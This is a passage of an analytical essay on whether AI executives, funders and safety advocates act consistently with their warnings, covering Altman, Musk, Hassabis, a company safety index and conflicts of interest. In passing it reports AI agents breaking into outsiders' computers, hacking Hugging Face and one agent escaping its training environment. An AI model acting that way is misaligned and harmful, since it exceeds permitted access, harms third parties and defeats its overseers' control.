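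Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been asking for less regulation in Europe. In September 2022, the company had sent EU officials a paper on their draft AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a label that brings heavy legal duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave such models lighter duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result. Altman also applied some pressure in person, saying in London eight days after his Senate testimony that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon added that it had no plans to leave.

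This is less contradictory than it looks. Altman wanted licences for models more powerful than any that existed, and he wrote in his May post that the risks of current systems were more like those of other internet technologies. GPT-3 would have fallen below any threshold he had in mind. But his advocacy was still selective. He wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for products already on sale, which suited the company selling those products very well.

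Altman's demands became milder as the models improved, when they should have grown stricter if his 2023 position was sincere. On 8 May 2025 he testified at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*). When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework and warned that America's lead over China was not large.

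Someone who has changed his mind can usually say which of his old reasons turned out to be wrong. Altman had asked for licences because powerful models might do great harm. In 2025 he talked about speed and China, which are reasons to worry about the drawbacks of licensing but don't show that the models had become less dangerous. The timing also counts against him, since by then the White House opposed regulation and had helped him announce a $500 billion plan for data centres. In his favour, OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in 2024, before Trump won the election, so he wasn't simply trying to please a new president. Commercial convenience explains both the opposition to SB 1047 and his 2025 position better than political convenience does.

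The return to oversight came in stages.

| Date | What Altman or OpenAI supported | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Licences for very capable models, and an international authority | ChatGPT had made OpenAI the industry leader |
| May 2025 | A light federal framework, with no approval in advance | China was catching up and the White House opposed regulation |
| Early summer 2026 | An option to slow or pause, if rivals did the same | Anthropic made a similar proposal within days |
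| September 2026 | Pacing, embedded evaluators and federal safety requirements | OpenAI's agents had attacked outsiders and Coxon had resigned |
| November 2026 | Shared limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people | OpenAI had paused some of its training |

Altman gave reasons for the last three in a post on 14 September. He wrote that progress had sped up, and that companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models, while much of the danger now arose during development. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any large round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Altman also said that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

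OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI announced it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. So OpenAI slowed some of its own work three months before Anthropic announced a delay. OpenAI was partly forced to act because its agents were breaking into other people's computers, while Anthropic's delay in November followed no such emergency. But critics who say that only outside pressure can slow a developer should take both companies' delays into account.

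His position was not popular in Washington, where Trump was calling fear of AI a hoax. The public felt differently after Coxon's resignation, and the Associated Press suspected both OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to win over voters before the midterm elections and investors before their share sales. Winning over investors is a less plausible motive for OpenAI if Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, as Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* indicates.

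Altman's message also varied with the audience. On 14 September he welcomed a federal framework. The next day, at a business conference, he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely without needing regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Later that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards. These positions are compatible if he meant that companies should start at once and governments should follow, which is roughly what his post said. But executives at the conference and diplomats at the UN would have come away with different ideas of what he wanted from governments.

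Altman had done something similar in July, when OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models and Anthropic refused. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide" between those who want to spread AI widely and those who want to restrain it. Altman would say that the divide is false. He fears both losing control of AI and leaving it in too few hands, which gives him some reason to take a middle position. But a company in that position can favour whichever side suits its next product.

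### A limit without a number

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called this "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), although in 2023 he had suggested capping the rate of progress.

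OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next. The product of these is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

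Perplexity is useful because a developer can calculate it early in training, before anyone has built a product. But language models overtook people at predicting text years ago, so the score doesn't directly measure how much smarter than people a model is. A developer can also make a model more useful, and more dangerous, without improving the score, for example by giving it better tools or more time to reason. OpenAI accepts that other tests are needed too, and has begun publishing its own perplexity scores even though competitors could learn from them.

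Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. Amodei's proposals that day at least included a waiting period in days and an agency that could stop a training run. Anyone who faults Amodei for not naming the level of risk at which he would stop should fault Altman more for being vague here.

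### Musk, from the pause letter to "Dario is right"

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every AI lab to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015. Less than two weeks before the letter came out, he had incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada. He announced it in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

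The case against Musk is less clear-cut than critics often suggest, because by xAI's own account Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so training it didn't break the terms of the letter. The terms themselves are the bigger problem. Only OpenAI was known to have a model as strong as GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have held it back while a newcomer hired staff and bought chips. Musk may have sincerely feared AI, as he had been saying for a decade, but he asked for a pause that would have set his competitor back a great deal while hardly affecting him. He also didn't tell readers of the letter that he was about to compete with OpenAI.

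He later defended xAI much as Amodei defends Anthropic. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build a good version. That argument requires the builder to be safer than the others, and xAI's safety record is very poor. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company an F and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. In the earlier inequality, *c* is probably higher than *o* for xAI, so its entry would add risk even if no time were lost.

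Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 is the best evidence on his side, because the bill would have covered his own company.

Musk's opinion of Anthropic has changed sharply. He had called the company "hypocritical" and "misanthropic and evil", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk made a striking reversal in his public stance on Anthropic*. On 9 July 2026 he wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic", referring to its chances of winning. In the same post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026), he praised Anthropic's models and promised not to cut off its computing power. By then Anthropic was reportedly paying his company about $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre in Memphis, according to the Star-Telegram.

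On 12 September, Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported his and Altman's support the same day. Musk's financial interests reveal little about his motive, because a slowdown could cost him rent if it reduced Anthropic's need for chips, but could help his own company catch up if it held back only the strongest models. Altman promised in his reply to admit evaluators. Musk made no promise against which his conduct can yet be judged.

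### Hassabis and the company he works for

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the most consistent of the three. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and at Davos in January 2026 he said he would support a pause if everyone joined. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that in September he said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and connected it with Google DeepMind's proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

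Google released two more models, Hydrogen and Neon, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. But OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that month. Hassabis's support for a standards body doesn't conflict with Google's releases, because such a body would set conditions for releasing a model without forbidding it. There would be a conflict if he had asked everyone to stop immediately.

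Google's broken or weakened promises are a better test. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation, and 60 British politicians accused it of breaking commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them. The 2026 index reports that Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments from earlier versions of its safety policy, and that outsiders can't tell who at the company could halt a release if its executives wanted to go ahead.

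Hassabis can fairly say that he doesn't decide what Google lobbies for or choose every release date. That makes him less likely to be a hypocrite than a founder who runs his own company. It also makes his personal assurances worth less, because Google can carry on as before whatever he says.

### Grading the companies on one scale

The index is the broadest comparison available. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas, and sent them a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the institute averaged the grades. The previous year's scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The comparison between years is rough because the institute has since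 changed some of the headings.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

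Anthropic came first both times, but its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 to 0.38. Converting the 2026 letter grades back into numbers puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 1.0 in governance, 0.7 in current harms, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety policies. The two are level in risk assessment and existential safety. Governance and information sharing therefore account for about 60% of the difference, and plans for controlling superintelligence account for none of it. No company had such plans in the previous edition either, which Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) the reviewers had found "jarring".

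This is awkward for Anthropic because its reason for existing is that it would handle the most dangerous systems more safely than its rivals, and the reviewers thought it about as unprepared for those systems as OpenAI. Governance and openness matter, because outsiders can't correct mistakes they never hear about, but they are only indirect evidence that a company's *c* is lower than everyone else's *o*.

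The index has several weaknesses. Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute admits it can't verify their claims or easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Reviewers could weight the headings as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. The index's evidence also predates OpenAI's pauses, Amodei's two essays on pacing and the leaked bill.

The institute isn't neutral either. It gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that it organised in 2025. Tegmark, who chairs it, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which employs Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Any bias from these connections would probably hurt Anthropic, which still came first. Musk's old donation also didn't stop xAI from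 falling from fourth place to seventh between December and July.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, applies a narrower test. It scores 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average was barely above half. OpenAI came top with 83%, which shows that Anthropic does not lead on every measure of safety. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero, but a zero could mean either poor security or good security that a company sensibly chose not to describe.

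Readers can learn little about lobbying from either measure. The index includes companies' positions on safety laws, but as one of ten headings under "information sharing", and the institute publishes a grade only for the whole group. OpenAI got a B− for that group while the institute was telling it to align its policy positions with its safety commitments. A separate score for each company's lobbying, with the letters and draft amendments attached, would help settle the charge of inconsistency more than another overall grade would.

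The index does help answer one question left open by Anthropic's retreat in February, which was whether its rivals would follow. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies "across the board". But in at least one case Anthropic followed a rival, because OpenAI had added a clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, that allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a risky model.

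### Is Anthropic singled out?

The index supports Anthropic's defenders quite strongly on one point. It concluded that reassuring public statements were out of line with commercial conduct and positions on legislation at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and it didn't name Anthropic. That conclusion predates the leak of Anthropic's draft bill, and Amodei may have been left out only because his statements are seldom reassuring. Still, it was at Anthropic's competitors that the institute's own experts found the inconsistency the MisAnthropic signers complain of.

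The same document contains a clearer example of unequal treatment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models and then reversed course. The reviewers explicitly held this against only Anthropic, partly because of a reported link between its model and an air strike on a school in Iran. That link is grave and deserved their attention, but Anthropic was also the company that lost a contract because it wouldn't drop its limits.

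The organisers' reply that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company is too strong. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, and Dorff and Whitmer point out that its business had a legal duty to put that mission before profit. Altman and Brockman also used safety branding in November 2026, when they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. But Anthropic depends on its reputation for safety more than the others do, and that difference is enough for the critics' purpose.

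Anthropic has attracted staff, customers and investors by presenting itself as careful about safety, so people may hold it to a promise that xAI never made. Similarly, a farm that sells sprayed vegetables as organic deserves a fine even if the farm next door sprays twice as much, because it charged extra for the label. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also signed the statement, makes a more demanding version of this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He faults the leaders of all the AI companies, but says that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject to what Coxon had really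 meant. Altman and Musk also fail to meet Soares's standard.

The statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" disputes the company's safety label, but it is easy to misread as a claim that its rivals are safer. An investor who sold Anthropic's shares for that reason and put the money into xAI would have moved it from the best grade in the index to one of the worst. thezvi avoids this mistake by writing that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment."

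Part of the hostility toward Anthropic has little to do with safety branding. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* describes software companies that felt betrayed when Anthropic launched products that competed with those of its own customers. Founders and researchers also object to its lack of support for open-weight models, and some researchers complain that one of its models won't answer questions about AI research. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* says that the company secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help AI researchers, and announced the limits only after researchers noticed. That complaint is about honesty, and it would be just as serious against a company that had never mentioned safety.

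Defenders worry most that if critics usually judge AI companies by counting broken promises, the companies' lawyers will advise them to promise nothing. Suppose one company promises ten safeguards and keeps seven, while another promises none and has two. The first has broken three promises and the second none, although the first is much more careful. Mistral already comes close to promising nothing. It has no published safety policy, its leaders play down the risks according to the index, and it scored lowest of all the companies, but nobody has gathered a thousand signatures against it. It is also much further from building anything that could escape human control, which is a good reason to worry about it less.

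The remedy is to judge conduct and promises separately, and to count missing promises as well as broken ones. The index does this fairly well, because it grades companies against a fixed standard. The four companies that didn't answer its survey all got a D− or an F. Companies haven't suffered much for being candid so far. Anthropic raised $81 billion the day after a thousand-signature campaign against it began, and its rivals have started to sound more like it.

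Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the companies, and he also chairs the institute whose reviewers ranked it the least bad. These judgments are compatible because guilt may depend on how well a company understands the danger and how close it is to creating it, and Anthropic is near the top on both. But Altman proposed licences and a speed limit in 2023, then told the Senate in 2025 that government approval would be a disaster, so by the same reasoning he must be nearly as guilty.

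## Applying the test to researchers, nonprofits and funders

People who have never trained an AI model can also warn about the race while helping it along. They may have given a frontier developer money, sent it recruits, advised it, bought its shares or made it look respectable. Many of these ties involve effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its members took the danger from AI seriously long before most politicians did, so some of them ended up building AI while their friends funded, studied or opposed them.

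A tie to a company doesn't prove that it changed anyone's opinion. It helps to ask how large the stake is, whether it came before or after the opinion, whether the person disclosed it, and whether they stepped aside from decisions that affected the stake. The most useful question is whether they ever took a position that would hurt their own interests.

The size of a conflict of interest depends on how much a person could lose by saying the wrong thing, and it is easy to misjudge. Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million of a company's shares and publishes a critical report that lowers the price by 2%. She loses $20,000. A researcher with no shares, whose $150,000 salary comes from a donor who likes the company, could lose the whole salary for publishing the same report. So a grant can bias someone more than an investment does, even though it looks like less of a conflict.

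### A grant, a board seat and an engagement

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of the money it gives away from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it explained why it was recommending a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the company's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from what OpenAI did with the money. It thought the organisations at the front of AI research would largely decide how safely the technology arrived, and it wanted to be close to one of them.

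OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but the personal ties were close. At the bottom of the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually frank, but Open Philanthropy didn't mention anyone stepping aside because of these relationships. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication.

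Critics say that Open Philanthropy helped to build the company that later set off the race. The money probably mattered little, since Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later. The approval of a respected funder that worried about AI may have mattered more, because researchers with the same worry could take it as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. Open Philanthropy hoped for this effect, and listed better careers for safety researchers among the benefits. Its plan to also gain influence through the board looks worse in hindsight. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Altman returned within a week.

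The engagement has turned out to be the biggest interest disclosed on the page. Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky and co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Forbes has estimated that each co-founder holds about 1.8% of the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That stake was worth about $6.8 billion at February's valuation of $380 billion. Nobody could have disclosed this in 2017, so disclosures need updating. Open Philanthropy later moved toward less disclosure by changing its policy on publishing such relationships.

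### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarised the charge that a group with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." Critics feared that the fellows would turn politicians' attention to AI's long-term risks and away from the harm it was already doing.

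The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find placements for a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Horizon's purpose as closing the gap between policymakers and new technology, and noted that its first funder had also backed OpenAI early on. Open Philanthropy gave $2.9 million to start Horizon, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

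"Covertly" is too strong, since Open Philanthropy published its grants. Horizon says its funders neither choose the fellows nor direct their work. That addresses the crudest version of the charge, in which a billionaire sends instructions to a Senate office. But a funder could still have influence without instructing anyone, by paying for a programme that attracts people who already share its worries.

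The link to OpenAI was a weak reason for suspicion in 2023, because Open Philanthropy held no shares in the company and no longer had a seat on its board. The link to Anthropic was a stronger reason, because Moskovitz had invested in its first big funding round in May 2021 and Karnofsky's wife was its president. Showing that the fellows favoured Anthropic would still require an example, such as a bill that a fellow changed to suit the company, and Fortune's summary of the accusation contains none. A fellow who persuaded a senator to support strict licensing could have helped Anthropic against start-ups or hurt it badly, depending on the bill's wording.

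### Anthropic's shareholders and its critics

A newer version of the charge concerns METR, the nonprofit that examined how fast Anthropic is speeding up its research. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, which he said then helped pay for METR's favourable reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the accusation without endorsing it.

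Forbes put Moskovitz's stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $12 billion at the price of November's share sale. He replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation. METR says it has never taken payment for assessing a named company, although developers give it free use of their models.

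Moskovitz's reply answers the charge of greed, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Someone who plans to spend $12 billion on good causes can want the share price to rise as much as someone who plans to spend it on himself, and may feel much better about wanting that.

METR's own record, which includes criticism of Anthropic's risk report, is a better answer to the charge that it favors the company. The critics' theory is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to bring in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web. If Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, were influencing his grantees, OpenAI would have been foolish to let one of them investigate such an embarrassing incident. It presumably judged that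 Redwood would be fair.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a similar pair of interests. He led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode, where Nathan Calvin works, and over $2 million for Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Calvin and Kokotajlo were among the first to spread Coxon's resignation thread. These figures come from *Follow the Power*, a partisan attack on the advocates by amuse on X. *Follow the Power* questions the independence of groups with such a funder, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

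But Calvin has been one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, so Tallinn's money has helped fund criticism of a company he invested in. Calvin also attacked Anthropic's draft bill for protecting the company too much, which counts against the idea that Tallinn funds critics to get rules that protect it. Tallinn's tie to the Future of Life Institute deserves more attention than his tie to Encode, because he co-founded the institute and its index ranked Anthropic first. But the institute has since condemned Anthropic's "reckless race", which counts against favouritism there too.

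Politicians now have these ties too. Public First, a political group that Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, whose AI bill, SB 1047, Anthropic had worked to weaken. The first AI bill on which he and the company disagree will be a good test for both.

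### Who was afraid to sign

Dan Hendrycks said that some organisations privately agreed with *The MisAnthropic Statement* but feared for their relationships or funding. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from his Center for AI Safety, argues more generally that researchers and nonprofits hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing grants or jobs, because the company's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder".

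The field has not had a "sole funder". Moskovitz and Tuna have been its largest donors, and Tallinn has been another important one. Each of them is an Anthropic shareholder or has close ties to one, but none of them leads the company. CAIS has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and still organised a campaign against Anthropic just before the share sale.

The description may come true, though. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. When the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer put those pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had donated in its history. At $1.5 trillion, the same shares would be worth about $150 billion to charity, or somewhat less after later investors diluted them. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would then cost charities up to $15 billion. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient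 Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving. A nonprofit that has received none of this money may still be careful not to offend the people who will hand it out.

The fear Hendrycks describes is plausible, but the newsletter names no organisation that felt it. Some groups may have declined because they disagreed with the text, and told him they were sympathetic only to be polite. He also has an interest in this explanation, since it lets him count groups that didn't sign as supporters. Someone could check it by surveying safety organisations anonymously on whether they agreed with the statement, and comparing their answers with their sources of funding. If the groups that expect Anthropic money agreed as often as the others but signed much less often, Hendrycks would be right.

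### Hendrycks's company and Aschenbrenner's fund

Hendrycks has faced the same questions himself. In 2024 the lobbying arm of CAIS co-sponsored SB 1047. That July, critics pointed out that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI models and might have found customers among developers who had to comply with the bill. He announced that he would give up his shares, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed it to give up theirs.

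He does well on timing. He was campaigning about the danger by May 2023, when CAIS published its statement on extinction, and the bill was already before the legislature when Gray Swan launched publicly. He does less well on disclosure, because he gave up the shares after others had complained. But he gave them up while the bill was still undecided and stood to lose a significant sum if the company prospered. Few people on either side of this dispute have done anything similar.

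Hendrycks's tie to xAI is more awkward. Time reported in 2023 that Musk's new company had named him as its safety adviser. He has said that he takes a token salary of one dollar and owns no shares, so money probably doesn't explain his work there. But an adviser lends such a company his reputation, and three years later xAI got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. Hendrycks can say that he went where his advice was most needed, but people at Anthropic explain themselves the same way. Since he accuses Anthropic of safety branding, he should say how xAI benefited from his name and what the company changed because of him. Readers of a statement against one AI company, released the day before that company sold shares, would also want to know that the statement's organiser had advised a competitor.

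Leopold Aschenbrenner has the most direct financial stake. His June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, told America to win the race and predicted that AI would soon need enormous amounts of electricity and huge numbers of chips. He was setting up an investment firm at the time to bet on such predictions, and said so. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that his fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

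He disclosed the fund from the beginning, and he evidently believes what he wrote, because he has bet on it. He has said that people who follow AI closely will understand it better than money managers in New York do. An investor who backs his own forecast is more convincing than one who publishes a forecast and buys something else. But the bet supports only his forecast that AI will advance quickly. His claim that America should build faster is separate, and his fund gives him a reason to like it whether or not it is wise. His proposal for a government-led AI project doesn't go against his interests either. It might if he owned only AI companies, but a government project would need chips and power stations as well. Support for a long slowdown would be a better sign of independence, because it could cost his investors a lot of money.

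### Joining the companies or opposing them

Career advisers have no shares to sell, but they may affect the race more than most investors do. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours has long pointed talented people towards jobs at frontier companies, including Anthropic. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, so a critic can connect Moskovitz's shares to Anthropic's recruits. But 80,000 Hours was listing jobs at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so the dates give little support to the idea that the recruiting was planned to benefit his investment. 80,000 Hours says in its defence that it looks for roles that reduce the danger and warns people about roles that mainly make models more capable.

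A person who takes such a job often reasons that somebody else would have taken it. If the next candidate would have done 95% as much, her joining adds only the other 5%. This reasoning works reasonably well for one engineer but badly for an adviser who sends hundreds of people, because the adviser adds to the pool of candidates from which the company would have hired the replacement.

This stems from a dispute that has divided safety advocates for years. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* describes it as a choice between convincing developers to stop and making sure the most responsible ones are in the lead. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that people inside the companies usually say that progress is inevitable and that they are the best people to make it safe.

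A better argument for working inside an AI company doesn't assume that progress is inevitable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things the world needs: ways of building more capable AI safely, ways of measuring the risk, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and says so at the top of the essay. At least the first two needs are much easier to meet with access to the newest models, which only the companies have. If everyone who was worried refused to work there, only people who weren't worried would decide whether to release a dangerous model.

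Opponents can point to what safety researchers have already done. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of which behaviour they prefer, which they saw as a step towards AI that does what people want. The technique also made language models pleasant enough to sell. ChatGPT used it, and ChatGPT's success brought Google and many others into the race. Amodei also helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Insiders can reply that somebody would have found the technique anyway and that models are safer with it. They are probably right about both, but the technique may still not have reduced the danger, since it made AI only a little safer while making it much more profitable.

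Insiders also make the work look acceptable. The commentator Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing", by which he means that a problem nobody can solve looks manageable because responsible people are working on it, though he accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, debated Shapira. He thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

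Insiders may also lose the freedom to speak. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz writes that companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that some employees need permission, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the warnings aren't marketing, since a company that used fear to promote itself would let its staff spread it. The pressure doesn't silence everyone, since Hubinger and Marks spoke out after Coxon resigned. But a researcher who joins a company to influence it should decide beforehand what would make her leave, and tell somebody outside. Mowshowitz also notes that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity, which answers the suspicion that he was protecting his OpenAI shares.

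### Whether the campaigners want power too

Dossier makes the opposite accusation, that groups seeking a halt want to control AI themselves, and cites their proposals as evidence. Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only project to build AGI.

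These powers would be very strong, and Dossier is right that people who fear concentrated power should explain who would oversee the inspectors. Miotti's consortium is the hardest to defend, because whoever controlled the world's only AGI project would have what the signers accuse Anthropic of wanting. But the campaigners aren't asking to hold these powers themselves. Governments would run the inspections, and MIRI would own no chips and sell no models under the treaty it proposes. Anthropic would have a valuable company in the future it prefers, while MIRI's preferred future would shrink the field it works in and perhaps its donations.

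Campaigners gain influence from fear. Soares used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but after Coxon's resignation about six members of Congress came to one of his meetings asking what to do. That is a reason to check his claims, but little reason to think he made them up, since he was saying the same things when hardly anyone would meet him.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) answers the fear that a halt would be permanent. She thinks that stopping too little is far more dangerous than stopping too much, and that people who gave up something as useful as AI would hardly forget to go back to it. Grace may be too confident. Agencies tend to last longer than the emergencies that created them, and officials who could lose their jobs over a disaster have little reason to declare AI safe. A treaty could address this with a clause that ends it unless governments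 renew it. Campaigners who want to show that they aren't after permanent control could ask for that clause.

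## Deciding what a proven inconsistency would show

The best candidate for a proven inconsistency is Anthropic's draft bill, which fell short of the conditions the company had set in June for overriding state laws. People tend to draw one of four conclusions from an inconsistency like this, none of which follows from it alone: the warnings about AI are false, the people giving them don't believe them, those people have no right to criticise anyone else, or nobody should trust them with power.

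| Conclusion | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The warning is false | The case for the danger rests on the speaker's word |
| The speaker doesn't believe it | A believer in the same position would have acted differently |
| The speaker has lost the right to criticise others | He excuses in himself what he condemns in them |
| The speaker shouldn't have power over AI | The failing is of a kind that would matter once he had it |

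### A smoker can be right about smoking

Rejecting a claim because the person who makes it doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too." *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes, which is true but doesn't make tobacco any less harmful to the son's lungs.

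Aikin thinks the son still has a point. We listen to an authority partly because we assume he means what he says, and his behaviour may be a better guide to what he believes than his words are. So the son has weakened his father's testimony, though the medical evidence is as strong as before.

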